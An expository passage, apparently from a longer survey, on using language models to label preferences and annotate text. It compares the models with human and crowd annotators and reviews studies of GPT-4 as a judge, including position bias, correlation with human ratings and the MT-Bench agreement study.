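In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google made the missing direct comparison between human and AI preference labels. They trained pairs of models in the same way, except that one learned from human labels and the other from labels by PaLM 2, a Google language model. The human labels came from the OpenAI summarisation study and from Anthropic's earlier conversations. The researchers tested several versions of the instructions for PaLM 2.

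The longest version of the instructions defined coherence, accuracy and coverage, much as a guide for human raters would. PaLM 2 was also given each pair of answers twice, once in each order, because its choice could depend on which answer came first. When the order was swapped, the smallest PaLM 2 model still chose the answer in the same position 56% of the time, compared with 18% for the largest.

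Human evaluators then judged the trained models against the model from which both had started:

| Human verdict | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful reply preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Reply rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

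The small differences in the uncorrected rates for summaries and helpful replies were not statistically significant, and evaluators had no clear preference when they compared the two trained models directly. The model trained on AI labels did better on harmlessness. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67, at 2023 list prices and excluding the cost of training annotators.

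PaLM 2's labels matched human preferences on 78% of the summary pairs. Lee and colleagues compared this with the 73% to 77% agreement between people in the OpenAI study, but the comparison favors PaLM 2 because they had kept only pairs on which the human rater was confident. Agreement was lower for dialogue, at 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness.

The reward model trained on human labels correctly predicted 79.3% of held-out human choices between summaries, and the one trained on AI labels predicted 74.2%, yet they produced equally good summarisers. Another reward model, trained on AI labels from a simpler prompt, scored 77.9% but produced a worse summariser, with evaluators preferring the competing summaries 59% of the time. A reward model's agreement with people was therefore a poor predictor of how good a summariser it would produce. Lee and colleagues concluded that researchers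 should judge reward models by training with them and having people evaluate the result.

"RLAIF vs. RLHF" also reports an experiment with no reward model, in which PaLM 2 scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training. For helpful dialogue, the scoring model and the model being trained started as exact copies, and people still preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time.

### UltraFeedback

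Companies could afford to collect human preferences, but most developers of open models could not. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) offered a public alternative, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time. It contains 63,967 instructions, each answered by four models from a pool of 17. GPT-4 scored all 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using written standards for each score, and explained its scores. In a separate step, it wrote a critique of each answer.

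The researchers compared GPT-4's judgments with those of three students on 400 pairs of answers, 100 of them from UltraFeedback. With ties allowed, random choices would agree a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time on average, and the students agreed with each other between 55% and 58% of the time. By this measure, GPT-4 could replace one student as well as another student could, although none of them agreed very often.

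Cui and colleagues also used GPT-4 to evaluate a chatbot trained on these labels, then compared GPT-4's verdicts with the students' majority verdicts on 266 pairs. The chatbot's average win rates were close, at 67.3% from GPT-4 and 64.3% from the students, but only because large differences on individual sets of instructions cancelled out. On one set, the win rate was 57.1% from GPT-4 and 68.1% from the students, and on another it was 61.0% from GPT-4 and 46.3% from the students, so a developer who used either set alone would have got a misleading result.

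Other developers soon trained on the data, and some of it was wrong. Argilla, whose software lets people browse and label datasets, sorted the answers by score, looked through examples, and found some with the top overall score of 10 but a scathing critique from GPT-4. It narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples and found the same mismatch in the data used to train Zephyr, a popular open chatbot. For its own model, Argilla replaced the overall score with the separate ratings.

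Reducing scores to one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer hides a choice about values, even when the scores are correct. *Helpful or Safe?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, re-scored 500 UltraFeedback pairs with other reward models. Two general-purpose models agreed with the dataset's choice on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. A model trained to recognise safe answers agreed on only 45.2%, slightly less than chance. The dataset therefore seems to favour helpfulness when it conflicts with safety, though this evidence also comes from models rather than people.

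### Whether the labels caused the improvement

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) questioned how much AI preference labels had contributed to the success of open chatbots. Developers usually fine-tuned a model on answers by GPT-3.5 and then trained it on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. The second step raised scores substantially, but models that were only fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers did as well or better. GPT-4's labels had mostly been making up for GPT-3.5's weaker answers.

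In these experiments, the same model, with the same prompt, supplied the preference labels and judged the results. Sharma and colleagues chose this arrangement to give AI feedback its best chance, so its failure to win is stronger evidence against it. The arrangement also meant that a study criticising AI feedback treated an AI judge as ground truth. The researchers warned against applying the result to human feedback, because people find it easier to compare answers than to write good ones.

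### Inherited errors

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models trained with an AI evaluator may inherit its flaws and amplify them. Lee and colleagues raise the same concern about bias and recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment. Bai and colleagues note that developers who need less human feedback may release models that few people have observed closely.

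Human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but more bias, according to a rule of thumb in the publisher Manning's summary of a chapter on synthetic data by the researcher Nathan Lambert. This explains why errors in AI labels are hard to notice. If three people each pick the better answer 73% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority will be right 82% of the time. Asking one model three times won't remove a consistent preference for long answers, since each verdict will favour length. The labels can still look reliable because the verdicts agree.

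Human labellers can share biases too. The crowd workers rewarded evasive answers, and the OpenAI labellers favoured copied sentences. Defenders of Constitutional AI can also point out that its principles are open to inspection. When Anthropic's assistant became preachy, the researchers could change the wording that guided the labels.

But reading the principles doesn't reveal how a model applies them. UltraFeedback had written standards for every score, and Argilla found the faulty examples only by looking at the labels. Having people check a sample of labels would address this more directly than writing a better principle. Researchers have also tried combining human and AI feedback. Lee and colleagues found no gain from adding AI labels to human ones for summaries. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes a hybrid method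 that other researchers developed after AI feedback made answers more harmless but sometimes less correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points to new work on using a small amount of good human data to correct a large amount of biased AI data.

### The balance in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 AI feedback had become a routine part of training. In his course slides *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, Lambert attributes the change to lower costs, faster experiments and better models. He argues that synthetic data worked in post-training only once models as capable as GPT-4 arrived, although Anthropic's 2022 results and Google's success with small labellers suggest that less capable models were good enough for some tasks. According to Manning's summary of his chapter, human data remains important at the frontier of what models can do and for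 establishing ground-truth answers.

Anthropic expanded its use of the method. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a long document explaining the values it wants its model, Claude, to have. Anthropic says that Claude uses this constitution to produce training data for future versions, including rankings of possible responses. The company gives no figure for how much human feedback remains, and Fortune (2026) describes the method only as not relying "solely" on it. Anthropic argues that publishing the document lets people tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended, but acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers wrote the principles and a model applied them, whereas *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors.

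## The 2023 study that set ChatGPT against crowd workers

Anthropic used a model's labels to train an assistant, whereas social scientists use labels to study what people write. To learn how many tweets about a law oppose it, for example, someone has to read and label thousands of them. Many researchers paid crowd workers to do this. In 2023, three researchers at the University of Zurich reported that ChatGPT, released a few months earlier, labeled text better than crowd workers for about a thirtieth of the price.

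### How crowd labels became standard

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online market for very small jobs, to repeat five labelling tasks that experts had already done. In one task, workers read 100 news headlines and rated each from 0 to 100 for emotions such as anger and fear. A single worker's ratings correlated at 0.42 on average with the experts' ratings, while a single expert's correlated at 0.58 with the other experts'. When the researchers averaged the workers' ratings, four workers matched one expert on average, although for fear even ten did not.

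In another task, workers chose which meaning of "president" a passage used. Their majority vote differed from the experts' answer on only one of 177 passages. The workers were right about that one, because the experts had marked the president of Egypt as the head of a company. All 21,690 labels in the study cost $25.82.

These results supported using pooled labels that somebody had checked against experts, but some researchers were already skipping the check. Snow and colleagues mention a study from the same year in which workers paraphrased 250 compound nouns and the researcher used the paraphrases as the gold standard for testing a program. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) says the 2008 results led researchers to adopt crowd labels widely for training data and benchmarks.

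### Doubts about the human standard

Researchers also asked people to rate computer-written text, often without saying what the ratings meant. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) examined 165 papers on text generation from 2000 to 2019, which contained 478 evaluations of qualities such as readability. The papers used 204 names for what Howcroft and colleagues counted as 71 distinct qualities. For 279 of the evaluations, the papers did not define the quality being rated, and for 311 they did not report the question raters answered. Howcroft and colleagues themselves had trouble agreeing on which quality an evaluation measured. In their tests, their chance-corrected agreement never rose above 0.25.

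By 2021 language models wrote well enough to expose another weakness. For *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues asked 780 MTurk workers whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a model. The workers were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3, compared with 50% for guessing. When they explained their answers on GPT-3, they mentioned form, such as spelling and style, nearly twice as often as content, and one worker believed that AI usually has terrible grammar. A short training session with examples raised accuracy to only 55%.

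Clark and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge a text's origin rather than its quality, so their result does not prove that they cannot judge quality. It does suggest that hurried readers rely on surface features, which GPT-3 already handled well. Such readers could easily miss a factual error in a fluent article.

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, tried to find human evaluations that other laboratories could repeat. Fewer than 5% of the 116 suitable papers gave enough public information. The researchers wrote to all 116 author teams, and only 20 supplied enough detail to continue. Those who replied but could not help most often said that they had changed jobs and nobody had kept the files. Belz and colleagues chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five. Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024), in *Common Flaws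 in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, later reported flaws in every experiment the project had selected. Some researchers had loaded the wrong system's outputs for raters to judge.

Belz and colleagues pointed out that automatic evaluation inherits this problem. When an automatic score is validated against human evaluations of unknown reliability, its own reliability is also unknown. A model can look good because it is compared with careless crowd workers, or bad because the labels used to grade it are wrong.

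### Four datasets and 6,183 texts

Researchers had tried language models as annotators before ChatGPT. In *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?*, Ding, Qin and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 label 3,000 texts from film reviews as positive or negative, then trained a small classifier on the labels. The classifier was right on 87.8% of a human-labelled test set, compared with 88.5% for one trained on 3,000 human labels. GPT-3's labels cost $11.31, and the researchers estimated that the human labels would cost $221 to $300. Classifiers trained on GPT-3's labels were almost useless for a harder task, which was to choose which of 64 relations linked two things named in a sentence, such as a country and its head of government.

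Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) compared ChatGPT directly with crowd workers in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*. Most of their texts were about content moderation, which means removing or flagging social media posts. They used 2,382 tweets and 1,606 newspaper articles on this subject from 2020 and 2021, and 1,856 tweets by members of the US Congress. They added 339 English tweets from January 2023 because ChatGPT might have memorised older texts during training.

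The simplest task was to decide whether a text was relevant to content moderation or, for the Congress tweets, to politics. In other tasks, annotators sorted tweets into six topics, decided whether a tweet supported repealing Section 230, a US law central to content moderation, and judged whether it presented moderation as a problem or a solution. The hardest task had 14 possible answers, each a way of framing a policy issue. Three political science students labelled the texts, with two students on each. Two MTurk workers then labelled each text under the same instructions.

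ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, also received these instructions, with no added examples, and labelled each tweet in a new session. It labelled every text four times, twice at a temperature of 1 and twice at 0.2. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are.

On average, ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than that of the MTurk workers, and each label cost less than $0.003. ChatGPT was more accurate on most tasks. It judged relevance correctly for 83% of the Congress tweets but only 59% of the 2023 tweets, although the question had just two possible answers. Gilardi and colleagues found that it misjudged tweets about the suspension of particular users, and blamed the lack of examples in the prompt.

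### What accuracy and agreement measured

Gilardi and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the trained students, counting only texts that both students had labeled the same way, so people remained the ground truth. ChatGPT could beat the crowd workers on this measure but not the students, because any departure from the students' labels counted as an error. Later researchers have sometimes missed this. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) describes ChatGPT as more accurate than either group, outperforming "both crowd workers and trained annotators".

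Leaving out texts on which the trained student annotators disagreed is reasonable, since nobody knows the right label for them, but it makes the task look easier. The students agreed on 79% of texts on average. Suppose ChatGPT gave the agreed label for 80% of those texts and matched a particular student on half of the rest. It would then match that student on about 74% of the whole set (0.79 × 0.80 + 0.21 × 0.50). The exclusion also helped the crowd workers, so it does not explain ChatGPT's lead over them. But a researcher who labels a whole archive with ChatGPT has to rely on its labels for the disputed texts too.

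The study also has no results for some tasks that people found difficult. Gilardi and colleagues tried to get the newspaper articles annotated by stance, topic and policy frame but failed, so they had nothing to compare ChatGPT's labels with.

The study's other measure, intercoder agreement, was the share of texts that received the same label twice. It was 56% for MTurk workers, 79% for the trained students, 91% for ChatGPT at a temperature of 1 and 97% at 0.2. The human figures compare two different readers, while ChatGPT's compare two runs of one model and so measure its consistency. Agreement between two students working separately is some evidence that the instructions are clear and that both understood them, but two runs of ChatGPT will usually repeat the same misunderstanding.

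Agreement and accuracy were only loosely connected in the study, with a correlation of 0.36. Lowering the temperature raised ChatGPT's agreement with itself by six points, but Gilardi and colleagues could say only that accuracy did not seem to fall. Consistency is useful because it makes a result easier to repeat, but it cannot show that ChatGPT understood the texts better than the students did.

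### Later tests against better alternatives

Snow and colleagues had shown that crowd labels work best when researchers pool them, but Gilardi and colleagues collected two crowd labels per text and did not combine them. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, criticised this and similar comparisons for testing individual workers instead of the whole process that careful researchers use. Several of the studies also selected workers by Amazon's "Masters" qualification, which He, Huang and colleagues call ineffective, and did not remove poor workers during the job.

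He and colleagues then ran a more careful version. They had 415 MTurk workers label 3,177 segments of research abstracts by their role, such as background, method or finding. The workers had to pass a qualification task, and the researchers checked samples of their work between batches. Workers gave each segment 20 labels through each of two interfaces, and the researchers tried eight ways of combining the labels. The crowd's best accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 83.6% for GPT-4.

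The crowd workers were still less accurate than the model, but by about 2 points instead of 25. The texts, task and model were all different, so better management of the workers may explain only part of the change. Combining labels from both sources gave the highest accuracy, 87.5%. Workers were better at recognising findings, and GPT-4 was better at everything else. But collecting 20 labels per segment costs much more than collecting two, so a researcher on a small budget may reasonably settle for GPT-4's 83.6%.

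Another option is to have people label a modest sample and train a small classifier on it. Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators?* on tweets from American news organisations. One task was to decide whether a tweet was political, and the other was to decide whether it contained an "exemplar", a person a journalist mentions to illustrate a story. They had 1,000 human-labelled tweets for each task.

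A classifier built on DistilBERT, a small, freely available language model, gave the best results on both tasks. GPT-4 matched it on political content. On exemplars, with a generic prompt and no examples, GPT-4 found only about one in ten of the tweets that contained one. The human annotators had found both tasks about equally easy, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.86 and 0.84, so a researcher could not have predicted from their agreement that GPT-4 would fail on one of them. "Exemplar" has a special meaning in journalism research, which may explain the poor result, and a prompt written for the task generally helped. The models in this test are now several generations old, but a researcher with a new concept still has to label some texts by hand to find out whether a model can identify it.

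### LLM hacking

Social scientists usually use labels to test a hypothesis, and a small number of errors can produce a false result if they are more common in one group than another. Suppose 30% of conservative tweets and 30% of progressive tweets discuss the economy. A model never mislabels other tweets as economic, but it identifies 90% of the economic tweets from conservatives and only 70% of those from progressives. Its labels would give shares of 27% and 21%. With 1,000 tweets from each side, that difference would be highly significant in a standard test, even though the true shares are equal and 94% of the labels are correct.

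In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often such errors change a conclusion. They use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion because of the model, prompt or settings used for annotation, whether by accident or on purpose. The name comes from p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses of the same data until one gives a significant result. The team used 18 models to repeat 37 annotation tasks from 21 published studies, collected 13 million labels and tested 2,361 hypotheses.

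The leading models in the study led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. Missed effects were more common than false positives. For some models, the risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for classifying ideology or framing. Gilardi and colleagues had included framing among the tasks for which they thought ChatGPT was promising.

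A dishonest researcher could distort results much more by choosing among the models and a few paraphrases of the prompt. In this way, Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed, hide 98.1% of the real effects, and reverse the direction of 68.3%. A reader of the resulting paper would see one ordinary model and one sensible prompt, not the versions the researcher had discarded.

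More accurate labels reduced the risk only modestly. In a statistical analysis of the errors, differences between tasks accounted for 21% of the explained variation, a model's performance for 8%, and the choice of prompt for less than 1%. No style of prompt was much safer than another on average, although a small change of wording could easily change the result for a particular hypothesis in either direction.

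A few human labels controlled false positives better than a large number of model labels. With 100 human labels and no model, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correcting for the model's errors. Corrections exist, but they cause researchers to miss more real effects. Even with 1,000 human labels, about 20% of conclusions were wrong.

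Few researchers seem to have worried about this. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers from 2022 to 2025 that tested or gave advice on language models as annotators in social science. Of these, 85 recommended using the models, at least under some conditions, and 48 of those 85 did not address validation. Only a handful mentioned that the labels could lead to false conclusions. A researcher who followed the advice in the 48 papers might use a model's labels as ground truth without deciding to.

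The figure of 31% depends on how Baumann and colleagues defined a wrong conclusion. They compared each result with the one from human labels and counted a change from just below the threshold of statistical significance to just above it as an error. Error rates approached 70% for results close to that threshold. A different group of human annotators might have changed many of those results too.

### When people disagree about the same texts

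In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) question whether human labels should be the standard. They took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts for each task. The three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled the texts separately, as did 13 language models and 165 crowd workers, all using the same written rules.

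Apart from one older and weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. Crowd workers agreed with the students much less. The models disagreed with one another mainly on the texts that divided the students. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified a vague set of rules, the students agreed more with each other and with the models. They concluded that much of what other researchers had called model error comes from ambiguous texts and rules, which leave no single correct label.

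This comparison is fairer than the one between ChatGPT and itself because it uses different models and different people. It supports what Gilardi and colleagues said about crowd workers and goes further, since the best models now do about as well as attentive graduate students. However, the students had not discussed difficult cases beforehand, which is how research teams usually raise their agreement. Nakamura and colleagues ruled out such discussions because the models could not take part. This put the students and models under the same conditions, but it also set an easier standard for the models than a well-prepared team would have.

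Similar rates of agreement also do not rule out uneven errors like those in the economic tweets example. A model and a student can each disagree with a second student on 10% of texts, but the student's disagreements may be scattered while the model's are concentrated in one party's tweets. Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people label a small sample to find gaps in the rules, then check that a model can apply the rules. Researchers would then run several models and have people review only the texts on which the models differ. This would catch ambiguous cases with little human labeling, but it would miss errors that all the models share.

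### Crowd workers who use chatbots

Crowd workers could use ChatGPT to do their tasks. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023), MTurk workers summarised abstracts of medical papers. The researchers recorded keystrokes and trained a classifier to tell human summaries of these abstracts from machine-written ones. They estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries.

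A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated the rate of language model use at around 30% when workers had no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. Summaries written with a model's help were good but resembled one another. Summaries from workers asked to avoid models were somewhat lower in quality, with fewer of the essential keywords.

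More recent figures vary greatly between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in mid-2025 about drones and privacy, and looked for signs of language model use, such as pasted answers. In the basic version of the survey, they suspected such use by more than 80% of participants on MTurk but under 10% on Prolific, a rival platform. Suspected use on Prolific fell to zero when participants were asked not to use AI. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers could not confirm who had used a model.

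These studies measured chatbot use in writing tasks rather than labelling. A worker who only has to click "relevant" or "irrelevant" saves less time by asking a chatbot, so the rates may be lower for labels, but a click leaves no text for a classifier to examine. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) needed human labels for posts about well-being, so it told participants not to use AI, blocked automated browser agents and flagged anyone who selected and copied a post. It also included three questions with a prescribed answer in every 30 posts, but Xu and Malkin warn that language models can pass such checks.

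Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers that came from a language model, and six of those 44 kept such answers in their data without any special treatment. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

If crowd workers submit a chatbot's answers as their own, comparing a model with the crowd partly means comparing two models. Researchers who validate a grader against those workers' labels could find high agreement and mistake it for human approval.

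### Pay and lost work

Crowd work often paid badly before models competed for it. Snow and colleagues paid $2.00 for 7,000 emotion ratings, so a worker who rated all 100 headlines in seven ways earned 20 cents. At two seconds per rating, the work would take 23 minutes. Many later comparisons between workers and models also underpaid the workers or did not report what they paid, according to He and colleagues.

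ChatGPT was cheaper than even this workforce. At $0.003 per label, 100,000 labels would cost $300 from ChatGPT and, at thirty times the price, about $9,000 on MTurk. Gilardi and colleagues expected their results to disrupt parts of the business of platforms such as MTurk, but they did not discuss workers' incomes. Ding and colleagues estimated that the 3,000 film-review labels GPT-3 produced in 14 minutes would have taken people nearly 17 hours. Neither study tracked workers' later earnings, so these figures show what researchers can save but only suggest what annotators may have lost.

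Nakamura and colleagues propose a procedure that would leave people with less work, all of it on the hardest texts. The researchers also found that crowd workers agreed with trained readers less often than the models did, which is a reason to assign those texts to someone other than crowd workers.

Workers who stay on the platforms also risk false accusations. Among the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers, 17 rejected the submissions, 17 blocked the workers and 7 withheld payment. Their evidence was often weak. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work. Only five researchers had used a detection tool, and no such tool is reliable. A rejected worker can lose future work as well as the fee, because researchers often admit only people with high approval rates. He et al. required at least 98%, so three rejections in 100 tasks would exclude a worker.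 Xu and Malkin paid all their participants, including those they suspected of using a chatbot.

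## How GPT-4 became the standard judge, from Vicuna to MT-Bench

Gilardi and colleagues could mark ChatGPT's labels right or wrong because trained students had already picked labels from the same short list. An open-ended request, such as one for a travel post about Hawaii, has no such list because many different answers would be good. In 2023, researchers began asking GPT-4 which of two answers to such a request was better. LMSYS, a research group from Berkeley and other universities, did much to establish the practice. In March it described its GPT-4 evaluation as "fun and non-scientific", and by June it was publishing GPT-4's grades on a leaderboard.

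### Vicuna and its asterisk

On 30 March 2023, LMSYS announced Vicuna-13B, a chatbot it had made by fine-tuning Meta's language model LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. Training cost about $300. LMSYS credited the chatbot with "90%* ChatGPT Quality" in the headline of the announcement, *Vicuna* (2023).

That number came from 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, which GPT-4 had helped to write. LMSYS collected answers from five chatbots. GPT-4 then read Vicuna's answer alongside a rival's and scored both out of 10, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. The totals were:

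| Rival | Rival's total | Vicuna's total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

Vicuna's 638 points are 92% of ChatGPT's 693, but that doesn't mean Vicuna had 92% of ChatGPT's quality. Vicuna's total ranged from 638 to 704 depending on which model GPT-4 graded alongside it. The same calculation would give LLaMA 74% of Vicuna's quality, although GPT-4 preferred Vicuna to LLaMA on more than 90% of the questions. The post also reports a plainer statistic, that GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as good as ChatGPT's or better on 45% of the questions, so it preferred ChatGPT's on the other 55%.

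The results did not depend on any human ratings, so GPT-4 served as ground truth. LMSYS was open about how little the evaluation proved, marking the result with an asterisk that led to the "non-scientific" footnote and warning in the post that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code or mathematics. Other developers were less careful. Later that year, Hugging Face's post *Can foundation models label data like humans?* complained of announcements that "our model is preferred to ChatGPT N% of the time", which omitted that GPT-4 was the judge.

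### The same answers in the other order

In May 2023, *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li et al.) repeated the comparison between Vicuna and ChatGPT with LMSYS's own prompt, then swapped the order of the answers. The prompt told the grader not to let the order affect its judgment. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer on 51.3% of the 80 questions when it came first and on 23.8% when it came second, and its two verdicts conflicted on 37 questions. ChatGPT, used as a grader, was far more biased, but toward the second answer. It preferred Vicuna's answer on 2.5% of the questions when it came first and on 82.5% when it came second.

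This tendency is called position bias, and it matters most when two answers are about equally good. When the other model was the weaker Alpaca, GPT-4's verdicts conflicted on only 4 of the 80 questions.

Three of the researchers also judged the 80 pairs and took their majority verdict as the standard. GPT-4 matched it 52.7% of the time (kappa 0.24), while the individual researchers matched it 71.7% of the time on average (kappa 0.54). The human figure is inflated because each researcher's vote helped form the majority. If three people chose at random between win, tie and lose, each would match the majority in 71% of the cases that had one.

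Wang, Li and colleagues raised GPT-4's accuracy to 62.5% by having it explain its reasons before scoring, and by averaging several scores with the answers shown in both orders. Accuracy reached 73.8% when people judged the 20% of cases on which GPT-4's verdicts varied most. Part of this second gain was automatic, because the people's majority verdict replaced GPT-4's in those cases and was also the standard for measuring accuracy.

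### The correlation studies of early 2023

Other researchers were testing graders against existing human ratings. In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) had GPT models score translations from 0 to 100. The translations came from the 2022 WMT contest, in which professionals had marked the errors in each one. When comparing two translation systems, GPT-4 agreed with the professionals 89.8% of the time about which was better, compared with 85.0% for the best trained metric and 70.8% for BLEU.

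GPT-4 did less well on single segments, where its Kendall correlation with the human scores was between 0.36 and 0.38, slightly behind the best trained metrics. One likely reason is that it gave 53% of the translations a score of exactly 95, which created many ties. Averages over about 2,000 segments could still separate two systems, because the better one received more of the high scores.

The usual test for summaries was SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by humans for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?*, reported an average Spearman correlation of 0.425 between ChatGPT's scores and the human ratings. The best older metric in their comparison reached 0.385, and no version of ROUGE exceeded 0.205.

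Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, raised the figure to 0.514 with GPT-4. Their prompt defined the task and one criterion, such as coherence. GPT-4 turned this into a list of evaluation steps, then read the article and summary and filled in a form with a score. Because whole-number scores produce so many ties, they replaced the single score with a weighted average:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + … + p(5) × 5

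where p(3), for example, is the probability that the model answers 3. GPT-4 did not reveal its probabilities, so they estimated them by asking 20 times. If it answered 3 twelve times and 4 eight times, the score was 3.4.

UniEval, an older and much smaller model built for evaluation, had reached 0.474, though Liu and colleagues described their lead over earlier methods as large. The choice of model mattered more than the procedure. The same method reached 0.401 with GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 reached 0.500 even without the evaluation steps. Liu and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 29 March 2023, the day before the Vicuna announcement, so GPT-4 became a grader of summaries and of chatbots at almost the same time.

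They also found that GPT-4 gave summaries by GPT-3.5 higher average scores than summaries by professional writers, even when human judges preferred the writers' versions. This result is hard to interpret because the human judges agreed with each other very little on this material. The researchers still warned that a model trained on such scores could reinforce its own biases.

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, hired three English teachers to rate 200 stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, and gave several models the same instructions. The teachers and the strongest models preferred the human stories, but text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from before GPT-4, showed a smaller gap in its ratings of how enjoyable the stories were. The teachers gave the human stories an average of 3.78 out of 5 and GPT-2's 2.59, while text-davinci-003 gave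 them 3.99 and 3.84. Its Kendall correlations with the teachers on individual stories ranged from 0.12 for grammar in GPT-2's stories to 0.43 for relevance to the prompt. ChatGPT sometimes refused to rate enjoyment on the grounds that an AI cannot experience it.

Paying a teacher to rate 200 stories cost $140, while using the model cost less than $5. Chiang and Lee recommended using models for quick checks during development and human evaluators before releasing a system. They advised researchers not to give up human evaluation altogether.

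These correlations for single texts are all well below 0.70, the threshold under which the medical institute that Reiter cites disregards a surrogate. The averages for whole translation systems were much stronger evidence, as they had been for BLEU. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) reports that GPT-4 gave every summary by one system full marks for consistency, so no correlation could be calculated for those scores.

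### Four versions of one question

Although several of these studies used SummEval, they did not ask their graders the same thing. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, compared the instructions for judging fluency:

| Who judged | What fluency meant | Scale | Summaries judged together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval's human raters | Well-written, grammatical individual sentences | 1 to 5 | Five |
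| ChatGPT, in Wang, Liang and colleagues | The same, with "disfluency" as the lowest score | One to five stars, or 0 to 100 | One |
| GPT-4, in Liu and colleagues | Grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure | 1 to 3 | One |
| Models in another study | No definition | A choice between two, or 1 to 10 | Two or one |

Rank correlation adjusts for different scales but not for different questions, so part of the difference between 0.425 and 0.514 may come from the wording. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) went further and replaced the word "consistency" with "faithfulness", because its prompt had no definitions and "faithfulness" seemed clearer. Its tests showed that changing the prompt could alter ChatGPT's results considerably. Adding SummEval's original definitions and instructions mostly did not bring the scores closer to the human ratings,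 so standard wording alone would not have solved the problem.

Chehbouni and colleagues also question the human ratings used in the comparison. A correlation with human ratings supports a grader only if the ratings measure the intended quality, and Howcroft and colleagues had shown that researchers often left that quality undefined.

### The MT-Bench agreement study

In June 2023, LMSYS's researchers published the more rigorous study that their footnote had called for, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023). They wrote 80 new questions by hand, each with a follow-up, and called the set MT-Bench. One question asks for the Hawaii travel post, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. Then 58 people, mostly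 graduate students earning about $35 an hour, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes.

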